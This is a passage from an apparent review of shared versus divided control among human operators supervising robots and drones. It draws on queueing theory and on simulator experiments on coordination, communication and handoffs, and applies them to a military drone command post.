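Software can also give each new flag to the operator with the shortest line and leave it there. For two groups of servers, *Comparison of Policies for Routing Customers to Parallel Queueing Systems* (1987) found that the best possible assignment would produce almost the same delays as combining the groups, and that sending each customer to the line with the shortest expected delay did nearly as well as the best assignment in every simulated case. The gap is larger in very large systems near full load, where *Join-the-Shortest Queue Diffusion Limit in Halfin-Whitt Regime* (2018) puts the average number of waiting tasks at about twice that of a single queue.

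This arrangement makes clear who owns each decision, because every flag has a named operator from the moment it arrives. Cao, He and colleagues (2020) add in *To Pool or Not to Pool* that call-centre agents could look up the background of customers waiting in their own lines. An operator could likewise check the history of her next flag. But each of drone 17's flags would go to whoever had the shortest line when it arrived, so the operator would often be new to the drone, as in a shared queue.

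Cao and colleagues also found that separate lines can give more customers quick service when a system is overloaded, an advantage that doesn't depend on slower work or unlike cases. They simulated 100 servers facing 20% more work than they could handle, with customers who gave up if they waited too long. In a shared queue, almost everyone had to wait, and 37% were served within 20 seconds. When each customer joined the shortest of the separate lines, about half were served immediately and 55% within 20 seconds. About 17% gave up under either arrangement.

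The other half waited longer, most of them until their server finished a complete two-minute case. The average wait for a customer who never gave up was 61 seconds, compared with 44 in the shared queue. For referrals that expire quickly, handling more of them immediately could be worth a longer average wait. Cao and colleagues show that the idle time in separate lines becomes negligible only when the system is large, so a team of five should expect a smaller benefit, if any.

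## Experiments with two operators and twenty-four robots

The formulas show how much extra handling time a team can absorb, but only measurements of people at work can show how much sharing adds. Two research groups compared shared and divided control directly, each using pairs of operators with 24 robots in the same search-and-rescue simulator. Michael Lewis, Katia Sycara and their colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University ran the first experiment and published it in several papers in 2010 and 2011. Fei Gao and Mary Cummings, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the second and published it with different co-authors in 2012 and 2014.

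### The search task

The robots drove through a simulated building that contained victims. Each operator's screen showed a small live picture from every robot he or she could control. When an operator noticed a victim in one of the pictures, he or she selected that robot, worked out where it was and which way it was facing, and marked the victim's position on a map that the robots were building with laser scanners. Operators could also steer a robot by hand, for example to free it when it got stuck.

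A victim in a robot's view corresponds to a referral in the command post, and the referral expires when the robot drives on. However, the robots did not alert operators to victims, so operators had to spot each one among 12 or 24 video feeds. A free operator therefore could not take the next case from a list.

The Pittsburgh experiment had four conditions. Pairs either took 12 robots each or shared all 24, and the robots either followed routes that the operators set or planned their own. Lewis and Sycara's *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams* reports 60 pairs, 15 in each condition. Wang, Lewis and Chien's *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* analyses the 30 pairs who shared robots. These participants were paid, came from the university community and had never controlled robots before. They trained for half an hour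 and then searched for 25 minutes.

Automatic planning helped pairs who shared the robots find more victims, an average of 15.9 compared with 12.3 without it. The gain came from covering more ground (730 square metres compared with 639), since both groups found about two victims per 100 square metres. Pairs who had to set the routes themselves left an average of four robots without any route.

### How clear the effect of sharing was

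The effect of sharing is less clear, and the group's own papers describe it differently. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *Teams for Teams*, called it "equivocal". A month later, Lee, Chien and colleagues (2010), in *Teams organization and performance in multi-human/multi-robot teams*, concluded that the results favoured pairs who shared authority over the robots. Lewis and Sycara write that the division of responsibilities affected performance, but they found no significant effect on a set of timing measures (p = 0.112). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the arrangement had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The time from selecting a robot to marking a victim was borderline, at 0.050.

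The summary of the journal article *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011) gives a result for automation but none for sharing. Gao and colleagues, who built on that article, report that it found no significant difference in performance and a slightly lower workload for pairs who shared.

These papers appear to describe a single experiment, so they don't count as repeated tests. Much of their disagreement comes from comparing different things. Wang and colleagues found an advantage only for the sharing pairs who actually worked on all 24 robots together. This comparison is within the shared condition, so it doesn't show that telling a pair to share is better than giving each person 12 robots.

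*Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (2009), an earlier paper, covers only manual planning. Pairs in which each operator had 12 robots searched a slightly larger area than pairs who shared all 24, but did not find more victims. In the group's previous experiments, one person with 12 robots was already at or over the limit in this task. The break-even calculation would also suggest a small disadvantage for sharing at such a high load.

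### Joint, split and mixed control

Wang and colleagues gave the sharing pairs no instructions on how to share and classified them by what they did. In joint control, both operators worked with all 24 robots. In split control, they divided the robots between them, which recreated divided control. The paper describes mixed control in two ways. In the summary, one operator is in charge and the other assists, while in the results section, pairs alternate between joint and split control.

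| Path planning | Joint | Mixed | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 8 pairs | 4 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Manual | 3 pairs | 3 pairs | 9 pairs |

Joint pairs found more victims than split pairs (p = 0.012) and marked their positions more accurately. They also had more misses. A miss occurred each time a victim left a camera's view without being marked, so one victim could account for several misses.

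The pairs chose their own strategy, so the comparison isn't randomised, and their choice was correlated with the type of path planning. Eight of the eleven joint pairs had automatic planning, compared with three of the twelve split pairs. If strategy had no effect and every pair scored the average for its type of planning, joint pairs would still have found (8 × 15.86 + 3 × 12.33)/11 = 14.9 victims, and split pairs (3 × 15.86 + 9 × 12.33)/12 = 13.2. The reported test implies an actual gap of roughly three and a half victims, so path planning could account for about half of it.

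Path planning could also explain part of the difference in misses. Robots that plan their own routes rarely stop, so more victims pass through their cameras' view. Sharing pairs missed 70 on average with automatic planning and 43 with manual planning. On the same assumption as before, joint pairs would have missed 62 and split pairs 50.

The strategies still differed in victims found per square metre when Wang and colleagues took path planning into account (p = 0.042). With automatic planning, joint pairs found 2.1 victims per 100 square metres, barely more than the average of 2.0 for all automatic pairs. The gap was larger with manual planning, where joint pairs found 2.3 compared with an average of 1.9, but the 2.3 comes from three pairs.

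Skill may also have influenced which strategy pairs chose. A pair that is coping can share control of all 24 robots, while a pair in difficulty may divide them to regain control. Pairs with joint control would then have done better because they were more skilled, not because they shared the robots.

When operators had to plan routes, nine of the fifteen pairs divided the robots between them, probably because the person who had set a robot's route knew where it was going and why. When the robots planned their own routes, that knowledge mattered less and most pairs did not divide them. If the same holds in a command post, operators will tend to divide the drones among themselves whenever referrals depend heavily on a drone's history, regardless of the written procedure.

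### Marks that operators deleted

In the Pittsburgh experiment, operators later deleted nearly half of the marks made under shared control, compared with about 16% under divided control. Wang and colleagues describe the deleted marks as confusions in marking. Duplication is one likely source, since two operators viewing the same 24 pictures can mark the same victim twice, from different robots or at different times.

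At a deletion rate of 16%, a pair makes roughly 1.2 marks for every mark that stays on the map, and at a rate of one half it makes two. If a deleted mark takes as long to place as any other, sharing raised the work per lasting mark by more than half. Two operators at 20% utilisation can absorb an increase of only 18% before separate queues become faster. This comparison understates the benefit of sharing, because some deletions correct a wrong position, which is worth some extra time.

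A queue of flags would prevent part of this waste. Once an operator selects the flag from drone 17, the software can remove it from everyone else's list. But if two drones film the same launcher and each raises a flag, two operators could still handle the same launcher without realising it. To prevent this, the software would have to detect that both flags concern one object, or the operators would have to notice it on the map.

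### The second experiment

Gao and Cummings recruited 48 people aged 19 to 47, most of them students, and formed 24 pairs. In 20 of the pairs, the partners were strangers. Half of the pairs were told to share control of 24 robots, and in the other half each operator was given 12. All the robots planned their own routes. Partners sat in the same room and could talk freely. Operators with their own 12 robots could see their partner's robots on the map but not the video from them.

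Each pair completed three 25-minute sessions. One session had no prompts to switch robots. In another, the software beeped and displayed a message suggesting a switch after an operator had spent 30 seconds on one robot. In the third, the software gave the same prompt and then switched the operator to a random robot five seconds later.

Sharing made no significant difference to the number of victims found, victims missed or wrong marks. Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli note in *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* that pairs improved after their first session. Excluding that session, the highest average number of victims found was 22.8 under divided control (without prompts) and 22.6 under sharing (with enforced switching).

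The way the pairs worked did differ, as these averages per session show:

| Measure | Shared control | Divided control | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks deleted | 8.3 | 6.0 | 0.066 |
| Time each operator spent steering by hand | 1,055 s | 1,167 s | 0.001 |
| Time the pair spent talking | 178 s | 53 s | below 0.001 |
| Number of exchanges | 31 | 9.5 | 0.004 |
| Average length of an exchange | 5.8 s | 3.4 s | 0.018 |

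In a 25-minute session, sharing pairs talked for about two minutes more than pairs whose operators had their own robots, and each operator steered for a little under two minutes less. Gao and colleagues suggest that operators with their own robots had more time to steer because they had less need to talk. Steering let them send robots to unexplored places, while talking helped sharing pairs avoid mistakes. The two ways of working produced similar results.

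Operators had time for the extra 124 seconds of talk in this task, but they might not in a busier one. The talk took up 8.3% of a session. If two operators already spend 80% of their time handling referrals, losing that much time to conversation is equivalent to handling times about 10% longer, which is the break-even point for a pair at that load. This assumes that operators stop work while they talk and that the amount of talk depends on the length of the shift. If it depends on the number of referrals, a busy pair would lose even more.

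### Talk and errors

Pairs who talked more made fewer errors. The correlation was −0.31, which corresponds to about a tenth of the variation in errors between sessions, and it remained when Gao and colleagues controlled for whether the partners already knew each other. This was true of sharing pairs but not of pairs with divided control, whose members could not see each other's video and so had less to correct.

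Gao's team interprets this as mutual monitoring, in which partners check each other's marks and mention mistakes. The slightly larger number of deletions under sharing supports that reading, but a correlation can't establish it, because pairs that are doing well may simply have more time to talk. Some sharing pairs spoke little or not at all, and the standard deviation of talking time, 199 seconds, was larger than the average.

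For a command post, the content of operators' talk matters more than the amount. An operator who says "that one's a decoy, there are no tracks" gives a colleague something to check. Saying "I'm on seventeen" only prevents duplicate work, which software can do more easily with a label on the screen. Gao and colleagues measured how long and how often pairs talked but did not report how errors varied with what they said.

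### What sharing did for the busier partner

After each session, participants rated their workload on the six scales of the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. Ratings were lower under shared control (p = 0.042), particularly for effort and frustration. Gao's team also compared the two ratings within each pair and found that the higher one was significantly lower under shared control (p = 0.012), while the lower one hardly differed. Partners also differed more in how many victims they found when they shared control.

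Together, these results suggest that the stronger partner took on more of the work and relieved the weaker one. Gao and colleagues call this backup behaviour, though they inferred it from the ratings and scores rather than counting acts of help. It need not have been deliberate, because when both operators can take any case, the faster one finishes sooner and takes the next, leaving the slower one with less to do.

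The p-value of 0.042 for workload is probably too low. The reported effect size implies that the test treated all 144 ratings as separate evidence, although they came from 48 people who each gave three, and one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. The finding is still plausible, because the Pittsburgh experiment pointed in the same direction and the mechanism is simple.

The relief also affects who owns the decisions, because the fastest operator in a shared queue decides the most referrals. If one operator needs 20 seconds per referral and another needs 40, and both are always busy, the first decides two-thirds of them. This is welcome if the first operator's speed comes from experience, but if it comes from carelessness, sharing sends most of the decisions to the person less suited to make them, and waiting times alone would not reveal the problem.

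### Simulating help between partners

To study backup more closely, Gao and colleagues built a discrete-event simulation, a program that plays through a session event by event. Victims appear in the robots' cameras at random intervals based on the recorded sessions. An operator may mark a victim correctly or wrongly, and may correct a wrong mark when the victim reappears.

The averages from a thousand simulated runs of each condition did not differ significantly from those of the real pairs. Gao's team had fitted the model to the same sessions, so this is a weaker test than a comparison with new sessions would be. The test shows that the model can reproduce a normal session with two similar operators and an even load. The next three scenarios go beyond those conditions, and nobody checked them against new pairs.

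**Uneven load.** In the original model, each half of the robots encountered half of the victims. Gao's team split the victims randomly instead, so one group of 12 robots might find most of the victims. With divided control, the operator of that group did most of the work while the partner had little to do and could not help. With shared control, it made no difference which robots found the victims. However, the operators' shares of the work varied more from run to run with shared control, so divided control gave a more predictable balance when the load was even.

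In one experiment, one operator took two to six times as long as before to handle each case. The slow operator's busy time rose to about three times the partner's with divided control, but only about one and a half times with sharing, because the partner handled more of the cases. The number of victims found changed little under either arrangement, but the number missed grew more slowly when the pair shared.

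In the last scenario, one operator had a probability between 0.2 and 0.6 of ignoring the queue for five seconds after running out of work. Under sharing, the other operator had to take on more cases. Divided control now distributed work more fairly when victims were spread evenly over the robots, but sharing still did better when the load was very uneven.

Sharing therefore helped in the simulation when work arrived unevenly or one partner was slow. It did worse when work arrived evenly, above all if one partner made less effort, but only in the sense that the work was less evenly distributed. Gao and colleagues do not report that slacking led to more missed victims, and a commander may care more about missed launchers than about fairness among operators.

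The slacking in the model is also mild, because it begins only when the operator has no case to work on. In a command post, it would be more damaging for operators to choose the easy flags and leave the difficult ones for somebody else, which a shared queue permits unless the software assigns the next case. The simulation doesn't include this behavior.

Earlier team studies cited by Gao's team also found that backup improved results when one member had far too much to do, but did harm when the load was even, because the helpers neglected their own tasks. Battle tends to produce uneven loads, so a command post resembles the conditions that favored sharing more closely than the original experiment did, although the evidence from those conditions comes from simulations.

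### Why pairs did not find more victims

Queueing theory predicts shorter waits when operators share a queue, but neither experiment showed a clear increase in victims found. One reason is that the pairs had little queueing to eliminate. Pairs in the second experiment found about 22 victims per session. If each successful mark took 35 seconds, the average in an earlier experiment, the marks took up 770 of the two operators' combined 3,000 seconds, or about 26%. For that case length and utilisation, the formulas give an average wait of 12 seconds with separate queues and two to three seconds with a shared one.

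Sharing should therefore save about ten seconds. Wrong marks and fruitless searches would raise utilisation and thus the possible saving, but probably not by enough to matter here. With divided control and no prompts, operators took an average of 103 seconds to mark a victim after it appeared on camera, with a standard deviation of 59 seconds between pairs. With so much variation, a ten-second improvement would be almost impossible to detect in 24 pairs. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference in marking time between the two arrangements.

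Most of the 103 seconds must have passed before anyone selected the robot, often because nobody had noticed the victim. Sharing doesn't shorten that time by itself. An operator who divides attention evenly over 12 pictures gives each a twelfth of it, and two operators who both watch 24 pictures give each two twenty-fourths, the same total. Sharing helps only if the two notice different things, an advantage that Wang and colleagues call redundant observation.

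The robots also needed little help. Those that planned their own routes explored an equivalent area without any human assistance. The Pittsburgh group had expected robots to get stuck in the cluttered building and keep the operators busy with rescues, the part of the job that load balancing should have improved most. Instead, most of the operators' work was spotting victims, and the queue of robots in trouble was too short for sharing to matter.

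"No significant difference" should be treated carefully for two further reasons. The number of victims in the building was fixed, so each one found made the next harder to find, and a fast pair could not find many more than a slow one. The samples were also small, with 12 pairs under each arrangement. Because totals varied by about four victims, sharing could have raised or lowered the number found by two per session without producing a significant result.

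Finally, the comparison was probably diluted, because pairs in the shared condition did not always share control of the robots. Twelve of the 30 pairs in that condition in Pittsburgh split the robots between them, and some of Gao's pairs did the same for part of a session. If every pair had kept to joint control, the effect might have been larger, in either direction.

Handling time, measured from selecting a robot to marking a victim, also did not differ significantly between shared and divided control in the second experiment (p = 0.331). This is the closest measurement to the factor x in the break-even calculation, and it suggests that unfamiliarity slowed operators only slightly. But even the operators with their own robots had 12 of them, for 25 minutes, in a building they did not know. They had little familiarity to lose by sharing, unlike an operator who has followed the same eight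 drones all morning.

### Robots that ask for help

The Pittsburgh group then made its simulator more like a referral system. In *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams* (2011), robots raised an alarm when they failed, but operators still had to spot victims themselves. Alarms did not increase the number of victims found or the area searched, but operators who could see every alarm at once noticed both failures and victims sooner than operators without alarms.

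Sycara and Lewis report in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams* that operators did worse when the software showed them one request from the queue at a time, in order of arrival, than when it showed them all the requests. This was surprising because every failure in that experiment took equally long to repair, so the order should not have mattered. In a second experiment, where repair times varied, the software showed either all the requests, only the oldest, or only the one with the shortest repair time. Showing the shortest first worked about as well as the full list on several measures and better than showing the oldest first. Operators also missed fewer victims with shortest first than with the full list.

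Neither experiment compared shared with divided control, but they suggest that a shared queue at the command post should not simply give each operator the oldest flag. This agrees with the calculations for short and long referrals. The experiments also show that alarms can speed up operators without making the whole mission more productive, at least when the alarms concern only part of the work.

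Pairs with divided control took an average of 129 seconds to mark victims when the software forced them to switch, compared with 88 seconds when it only suggested a switch. Gao and colleagues think that the forced switch interrupted unfinished work and that operators then needed time to regain situation awareness. A command post that limits the time per referral could create the same problem, particularly if the interrupted case returns to the queue and a second operator has to start again.

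### From the simulator to a command post

The participants had 15 to 30 minutes of training. Trained crews would know the display, have agreed phrases and recognise each other's weaknesses, which should make coordination easier. They would also gain more from having their own drones, because experienced operators remember more about what they have seen. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

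Both experiments used pairs, as did a later one with real machines, *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021), in which each pair controlled nine robots. Two people in one room can keep track of each other with a glance, but a team of five contains ten pairs who may duplicate each other's work. In *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015) saw several operators send vehicles to the same contact even in three-person teams.

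The consequences of an error were also small. An operator who marked a victim in the wrong place could delete the mark and try again, and marking a victim twice wasted only a little time. If a referral leads to an attack, a colleague has to correct any error before the decision takes effect. Discussion could then be more valuable than it was in the search task, but the launcher may have moved by the time two operators agree. Participants in the two experiments did not face this trade-off because none of them had to decide whether to use force.

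## Experiments on crew size, division of work and communication

The 24-robot studies compared two ways of organising a pair but didn't test people working alone, so they can't show how much the second person contributed. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs in a simulated bomb-clearance task. Nine pairs were married couples and seven were friends, so they probably coordinated more easily than strangers would.

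Half of the individuals and half of the pairs used six robots to look for bombs in five buildings. The rest had the same six robots plus eight mine-sweepers for the ground outside. The bomb-sniffing robots needed close attention because the operator had to find each bomb by following a colour gradient. A mine-sweeper covered an area the operator drew on the map, but it could get stuck on obstacles. Partners saw the same map, could command any robot and could send each other typed messages.

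### What the second operator added

| First 20 minutes | Person alone | Each member of a pair | Pair together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs found (bombs only) | 5 | 3.56 | 7.1 |
| Robots in use (bombs only) | 3.47 | 2.19 | 4.4 |
| Mines found (bombs and mines) | 28 | 15.25 | 30.5 |

Adding a second operator increased output by about two bombs or two to three mines. Output per person fell by 29% for bombs and 46% for mines, but with only eight individuals and eight pairs in each condition, the fall for bombs was not statistically significant (p = 0.192).

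Whetten and colleagues blame the task more than the teamwork. There were six robots for five buildings, so moving more robots at once could not speed up the search much, a limit the researchers call task saturation. Most of the mines lay near building entrances, and once the operators had cleared those, the rest were scattered and harder to find. The researchers call this task diffusion. Both explanations are plausible, but pairs may also have lost time to messages or to getting in each other's way, and the experiment can't separate these losses from the limits of the task.

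Adding a second operator had a clearer effect on workload. A simulated commander asked a question in the chat window every 12 or 13 seconds, mixed in with irrelevant messages. When there were both bombs and mines to find, each member of a pair answered 42% more of these questions than a person working alone (p = 0.042) and reported 27% less time pressure. In both versions of the task, each member of a pair also handled over 35% fewer robots. Whetten and colleagues conclude that pairs had spare capacity they could not use in this task.

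A command post in a quiet hour could produce similar figures. With few referrals to handle, an extra operator would raise output very little, and the benefit of having spare attention would show only when referrals arrived faster. A commander who judged crew size by output in quiet periods would probably set it too low.

When partners gave a robot conflicting commands, it followed the last one it received. This rule keeps the robot moving, but it lets one person overrule the other without either of them noticing. Suppose one operator sends drone 17 back for another pass over a vehicle, and a colleague who is sure the vehicle is a decoy sends the drone home a moment later. The drone flies home, though nobody has compared the two judgements. Whetten and colleagues do not report how often partners overrode each other, so it is unknown how much harm this rule does.

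### The simulated value of spare time

Whetten and colleagues built a simulation to estimate the value of an operator's spare capacity. In it, a robot's performance rises while the operator attends to it and declines while it works alone. In the version they report, each robot needs attention a tenth of the time, so a fully occupied operator can run ten. An operator with fewer robots can return to each one before its performance has fallen to the minimum, and so raise it higher than before. Total output peaked with five robots, when half of the operator's time was free.

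They then compared one operator running ten robots with two operators running five each, and deducted 20% from the pair's output to account for communication. The pair still did better, but the 20% was an assumption rather than a measurement. Each simulated operator also had separate robots, so the result applies to adding operators who divide the robots between them, not to operators who share them.

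The model's starting point also favours spare time. According to its equations, a fully occupied operator's robots run at 5% of their maximum performance on average, so extra attention can help a great deal. A surveillance drone that searches well by itself would gain much less from an additional visit.

### Specialists and all-rounders

Whetten and colleagues did not assign roles, but in many pairs one partner concentrated on the mines and the other on the buildings. The partner who found more mines averaged 26 and the other averaged 4. They measured specialisation as the difference between the numbers of mine-sweepers the two partners controlled, which correlated at 0.89 with the number of mines the pair found. The same measure for bomb-sniffing robots was unrelated to the number of bombs found (−0.04).

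The figure of 0.89 comes from only eight pairs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. The measure also depends on how many mine-sweepers a pair used. A pair that ran one sweeper could score at most one, while a pair whose specialist ran five could score five, and more sweepers will usually find more mines whoever controls them. People who worked alone found 28 mines, slightly more than the specialists did, even though they also had to look for bombs. Specialisation may have been a convenient way to divide the work, but these results don't show that it improved anyone's performance.

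Gao and colleagues assigned the roles themselves in their work on three-person teams. Ten teams each handled 16 contacts, which appeared on a map as unknown objects. A scout vehicle had to identify each contact before a rescue vehicle dropped aid to it or a tactical vehicle neutralised it. In specialist teams, one operator had all three scouts, another had the rescue vehicles and the third had the tactical vehicles. In all-round teams, which Gao and colleagues call "divisional", each operator had one vehicle of each type and could take any contact, much as in a shared queue.

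Specialist teams did better when a new contact appeared every 30 seconds, and all-round teams did better when the contacts came in two bunches. Specialist teams were faster overall. The paper reports an F value of 1.484 and a p-value below 0.01 for this overall difference, but that F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.23, so at least one of the two must be a misprint.

The pattern agrees with queueing theory. When cases arrive at regular intervals, few have to wait, so the coordination costs of a shared queue outweigh its small benefit. When they arrive in bunches, the scout specialist becomes a bottleneck while the other two operators wait for identified contacts. Referrals in battle are more likely to arrive in bunches than every 30 seconds, which favours all-rounders, provided every operator has the skill and authority to decide each type of case.

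### Duplicated work and idle vehicles

All-round teams lost time because operators did not know what their teammates were doing. Four times in a row, an operator in one team, called Charlie, chose a contact that a teammate had already claimed. At that point, five of the team's nine vehicles were idle and nobody had sent one to contact 5. Pooling is supposed to prevent vehicles from sitting idle while a contact waits, but the theory assumes that a free server knows which case is next, and Charlie had to work that out from a map and a chat window.

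Gao and colleagues counted two kinds of conflict. In the first, two vehicles headed for the same contact, which happened about 17 times per session in all-round teams and 10 times in specialist teams. Some of these may not have been mistakes, because operators could send a rescue or tactical vehicle ahead before the scout had finished. The second kind, in which two operators tried to work on the same contact, is easier to interpret and happened 3.4 times per session in all-round teams and never in specialist teams.

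Each contact needed two tasks, so 3.4 conflicts is roughly one for every nine tasks. If two operators in the command post duplicated one referral in nine from start to finish, the work per referral would rise by about 11%. That is the most a pair at 80% utilisation can absorb before separate queues become faster, and more than half of what five operators can absorb. If the software rejected the later attempt and the operator lost only five seconds, the increase would be about 2%. Locking each open referral is therefore worthwhile even if duplicates are fairly rare.

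### Showing operators which cases are taken

In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues gave 24 all-round teams two displays for seeing which contacts were free. One made a contact small and white as soon as someone assigned a vehicle to it. The other listed the contacts that had no vehicle. Every team worked with each display alone, with both and with neither.

| Display | Average time to complete a contact | Chat messages per session | Workload (0 to 100) |
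|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 292 s | 13.8 | 49.8 |
| Claimed contacts small and white | 277 s | 5.8 | 47.8 |
| List of unclaimed contacts | 262 s | 5.2 | 47.5 |
| Both | 242 s | 5.0 | 45.9 |

With both displays, teams took 50 seconds (17%) less to complete a contact. This is the most direct measurement in these experiments of the delay caused by poor coordination, since the vehicles and tasks stayed the same and only the information about teammates changed.

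The white icons greatly reduced conflicts and the list alone hardly did, but completion times were shorter with the list. That difference in times may be due to chance, but it suggests that duplicated work was only part of the problem. Operators said that the list helped them notice new contacts and check for forgotten ones, which a changed icon does less well on a crowded map. However, the white icons hid the type of contact, and the list covered part of the map, so teams kept it hidden for about a fifth of the time.

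The time operators spent on tasks did not change significantly. Travel time did, falling by about eight seconds, either because fewer vehicles drove to the same contact or because teams sent closer ones. The rest of the saving presumably came from changes too small to detect individually. The break-even calculation for shared queues can miss such effects because it counts only the extra time an operator spends on a referral. A team can have normal handling times and still lose time because a vehicle goes to the wrong place or nobody picks up a case.

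### When talk helps

The evidence on communication seems contradictory at first. In Gao and colleagues' experiment with assigned roles, contacts waited less time to be assigned a vehicle when teams sent more messages (r = −0.43). But in the experiment with the displays, teams finished sooner while sending fewer than half as many messages.

In *Communication Overhead: The Hidden Cost of Team Cognition* (2004), MacMillan, Entin and Serfaty studied six-person teams that commanded a joint mission of air and sea forces. According to Gao and colleagues' summary, these teams also performed better when they had less need to coordinate and communicated at a lower rate. This is an association, and teams already in trouble may talk more as a result. Still, the staff of a joint task force resembles a command post more closely than a team of three students with nine vehicles does.

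The results are consistent if the value of talking depends on what else operators can see. Without a display of claimed contacts, operators could only learn that a contact was free through a message, so silent teams did worse. Once the screen showed which contacts were claimed, most of those messages became unnecessary. Gao and colleagues sorted the messages by content and found the largest drop in operators' reports of what they were working on or about to do. Messages about strategy and requests to teammates were less common to begin with and fell by less.

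Speech has a further advantage over a display, because people can use it for things the designers did not foresee. *Sharing the Control of Robot Swarms Among Multiple Human Operators* (Miyauchi, Lopes and Groß, 2023) assigned 26 pairs either to talk freely or to communicate only through the interface, where an operator could ask for a certain number of robots and do little else. *Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, by Miyauchi, Talamali and colleagues, reports that the talking pairs completed more tasks. It is hard to know how much of this is due to speech itself, since the interface allowed so little communication and the silent participants did not know who their partner was. The 2021 experiment in which pairs controlled nine real robots also compared talking with communication through the interface, and the paper on it recommended combining the two.

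Many of the highest-scoring silent pairs learned to send each other robots without being asked, using the size of a task to estimate how many their partner would need. Operators in a command post could do something similar if each could see how many flags were waiting for the others.

Communication with people outside the crew also takes time. The m:N Working Group's *Meeting Summary* (2025) describes a talk by Julie Adams of Oregon State University, who studies pilots supervising delivery drones. Adams concluded that communication requirements, rather than the number of drones, drove changes in workload and performance. These pilots worked alone, so the finding does not show how communication within a crew affects either one. But it suggests that the ratio of drones to operators is a poor basis for crew size if some operators also have to answer the radio.

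### Borrowing robots and drones

The Sheffield experiment by Miyauchi and colleagues also tested an arrangement between shared and divided control, in which each operator had a group of robots but could lend some to the other. Twenty small simulated robots followed two leaders, one per operator. Tasks appeared around an arena and needed between one and twelve robots each. Each operator saw only the view from their own leader, without an overhead map. Each pair of operators worked once with borrowing and once without. Without borrowing, both groups had to travel to any task that was too large for one group.

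Borrowing did not clearly raise scores, but it significantly reduced the total distance the robots travelled. Participants found it useful, and one said it gave each group more independence. Some pairs used it to specialise, with one partner collecting robots for large tasks while the other went from one small task to the next.

The scoring may have hidden part of the benefit of borrowing robots. Each task earned one point per robot required and occupied its robots for 5 seconds (for one robot) to 30 seconds (for twelve). Excluding travel, a six-robot task therefore earned 0.37 points per second and a twelve-robot task 0.40. An operator who borrowed six robots for a twelve-robot task gained very little, while the lender had fewer robots to use. Borrowing might look better where large tasks matter more than their share of the points, as a launcher matters more than a truck.

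Miyauchi and colleagues later repeated the arrangement with real robots, and two operators completed five tasks in two and a half minutes. The trial showed that the system works outside a simulator, but it included no comparison with operators working separately.

Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, studied how operators borrowed drones from each other in a military scenario. The project involved NASA, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and Israeli partners, including the Ministry of Defense. Six pairs of young men who played a lot of video games shared either three or five simulated drones. One partner watched a building entrance in a city, and the other watched a suburban road. Either could request a drone from the other, who had to approve the transfer. Before an attack, the operator had to confirm the target with a second drone's camera,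 so a pair with three drones had only one left for everything else during an attack.

Pairs marked 68% of civilian vehicles with five drones and 55% with three, but the extra drones did not make them significantly more accurate at tracking or attacking military vehicles. Fern and colleagues infer that partners moved scarce drones to the most important task and let performance on the others decline. This inference is reasonable, but they do not report how often partners transferred drones, and they had no condition that prevented transfers, so we cannot tell how much transfers contributed. Self-rated workload was moderate with either number of drones.

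The experiment also tested aids for managing several drones. Some showed where every camera was pointing or linked two cameras to the same spot. With these aids, operators attacked only 32% of the right targets, compared with 56% by hand, although they were about twice as fast in the city. Other aids were "plays", single commands that sent drones to watch a building or follow a route. With plays, operators were as fast as with the camera aids, and their accuracy was 60%. Fern and colleagues think that the participants had not learned when to use the camera aids. Extra information about the team's drones can therefore take up attention as well as save it, at least for beginners.

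In both borrowing experiments, vehicles were scarce, so they went to the operator who needed them. In the command post the scarce resource is attention, and an operator with six waiting flags would rather give drones away than borrow a colleague's. The experiments show that two people can manage a flexible division of vehicles, but not how well an operator copes with a case that arrives unexpectedly from a colleague's sector.

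### Measured and inferred coordination costs

Experimenters have measured talk, duplicated work and the delay when operators cannot see what their teammates have claimed. Most of the figures come from Gao and colleagues, who found, for example, that partners who shared 24 robots talked for two extra minutes and that better displays saved 50 seconds per contact. All the figures come from simulator experiments, mostly with students. They also depend on the interface, and a better screen can remove much of the overhead, so a military planner should not treat any of them as a constant.

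Other drawbacks are inferred or assumed. The experimenters did not time how long an operator needed to understand a vehicle that a partner had been using, and the simulators transferred control instantly. The 20% communication loss in Whetten and colleagues' simulation was assumed rather than measured. The harm from unclear decision ownership is also inferred, because the experimenters counted conflicting assignments but did not ask who felt responsible for a decision or whether two people had each left it to the other.

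The largest gap in the research is how coordination costs grow with crew size. The experiments used teams of two, three and six, but on different tasks, so there is little to learn from comparing them about how a fourth or fifth member affects the others. Crew design for drones is still an open problem in civil aviation too, where most safety regulators let a crew fly only one aircraft at a time. Marshall, Sanderson and Neal (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach To Work Design for Crew*, wrote that how to distribute work among the crew of several aircraft "is still unknown". *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) addresses the gap directly, using a desktop simulation to study how coordinating several aircraft between several operators makes the job more complex.

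In the running example, whether to add a sixth operator depends on the missing number. Five operators who share a queue need an average of 47 seconds per referral, 17 for waiting and 30 for handling. A sixth would cut the total to 34 seconds if nothing else changed. But if the larger team took about five seconds longer to handle each referral, because of extra talk or less familiarity with each drone, the gain would disappear. If a sixth member reduced everyone's output by the 20% that Whetten and colleagues assumed for a pair, handling would take 25% longer and the total would rise to about a minute.

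## Handing a vehicle from one operator to another

A real handoff takes several steps, unlike the instant transfers in the borrowing experiments. Suppose jamming has left one of the five operators in the command post with more flags than she can handle, so she wants to give up one of her eight drones. She has to find a colleague who can take one, choose which to pass on and tell him what he needs to know about it. Control then moves from her console to his, and both check that he has it.

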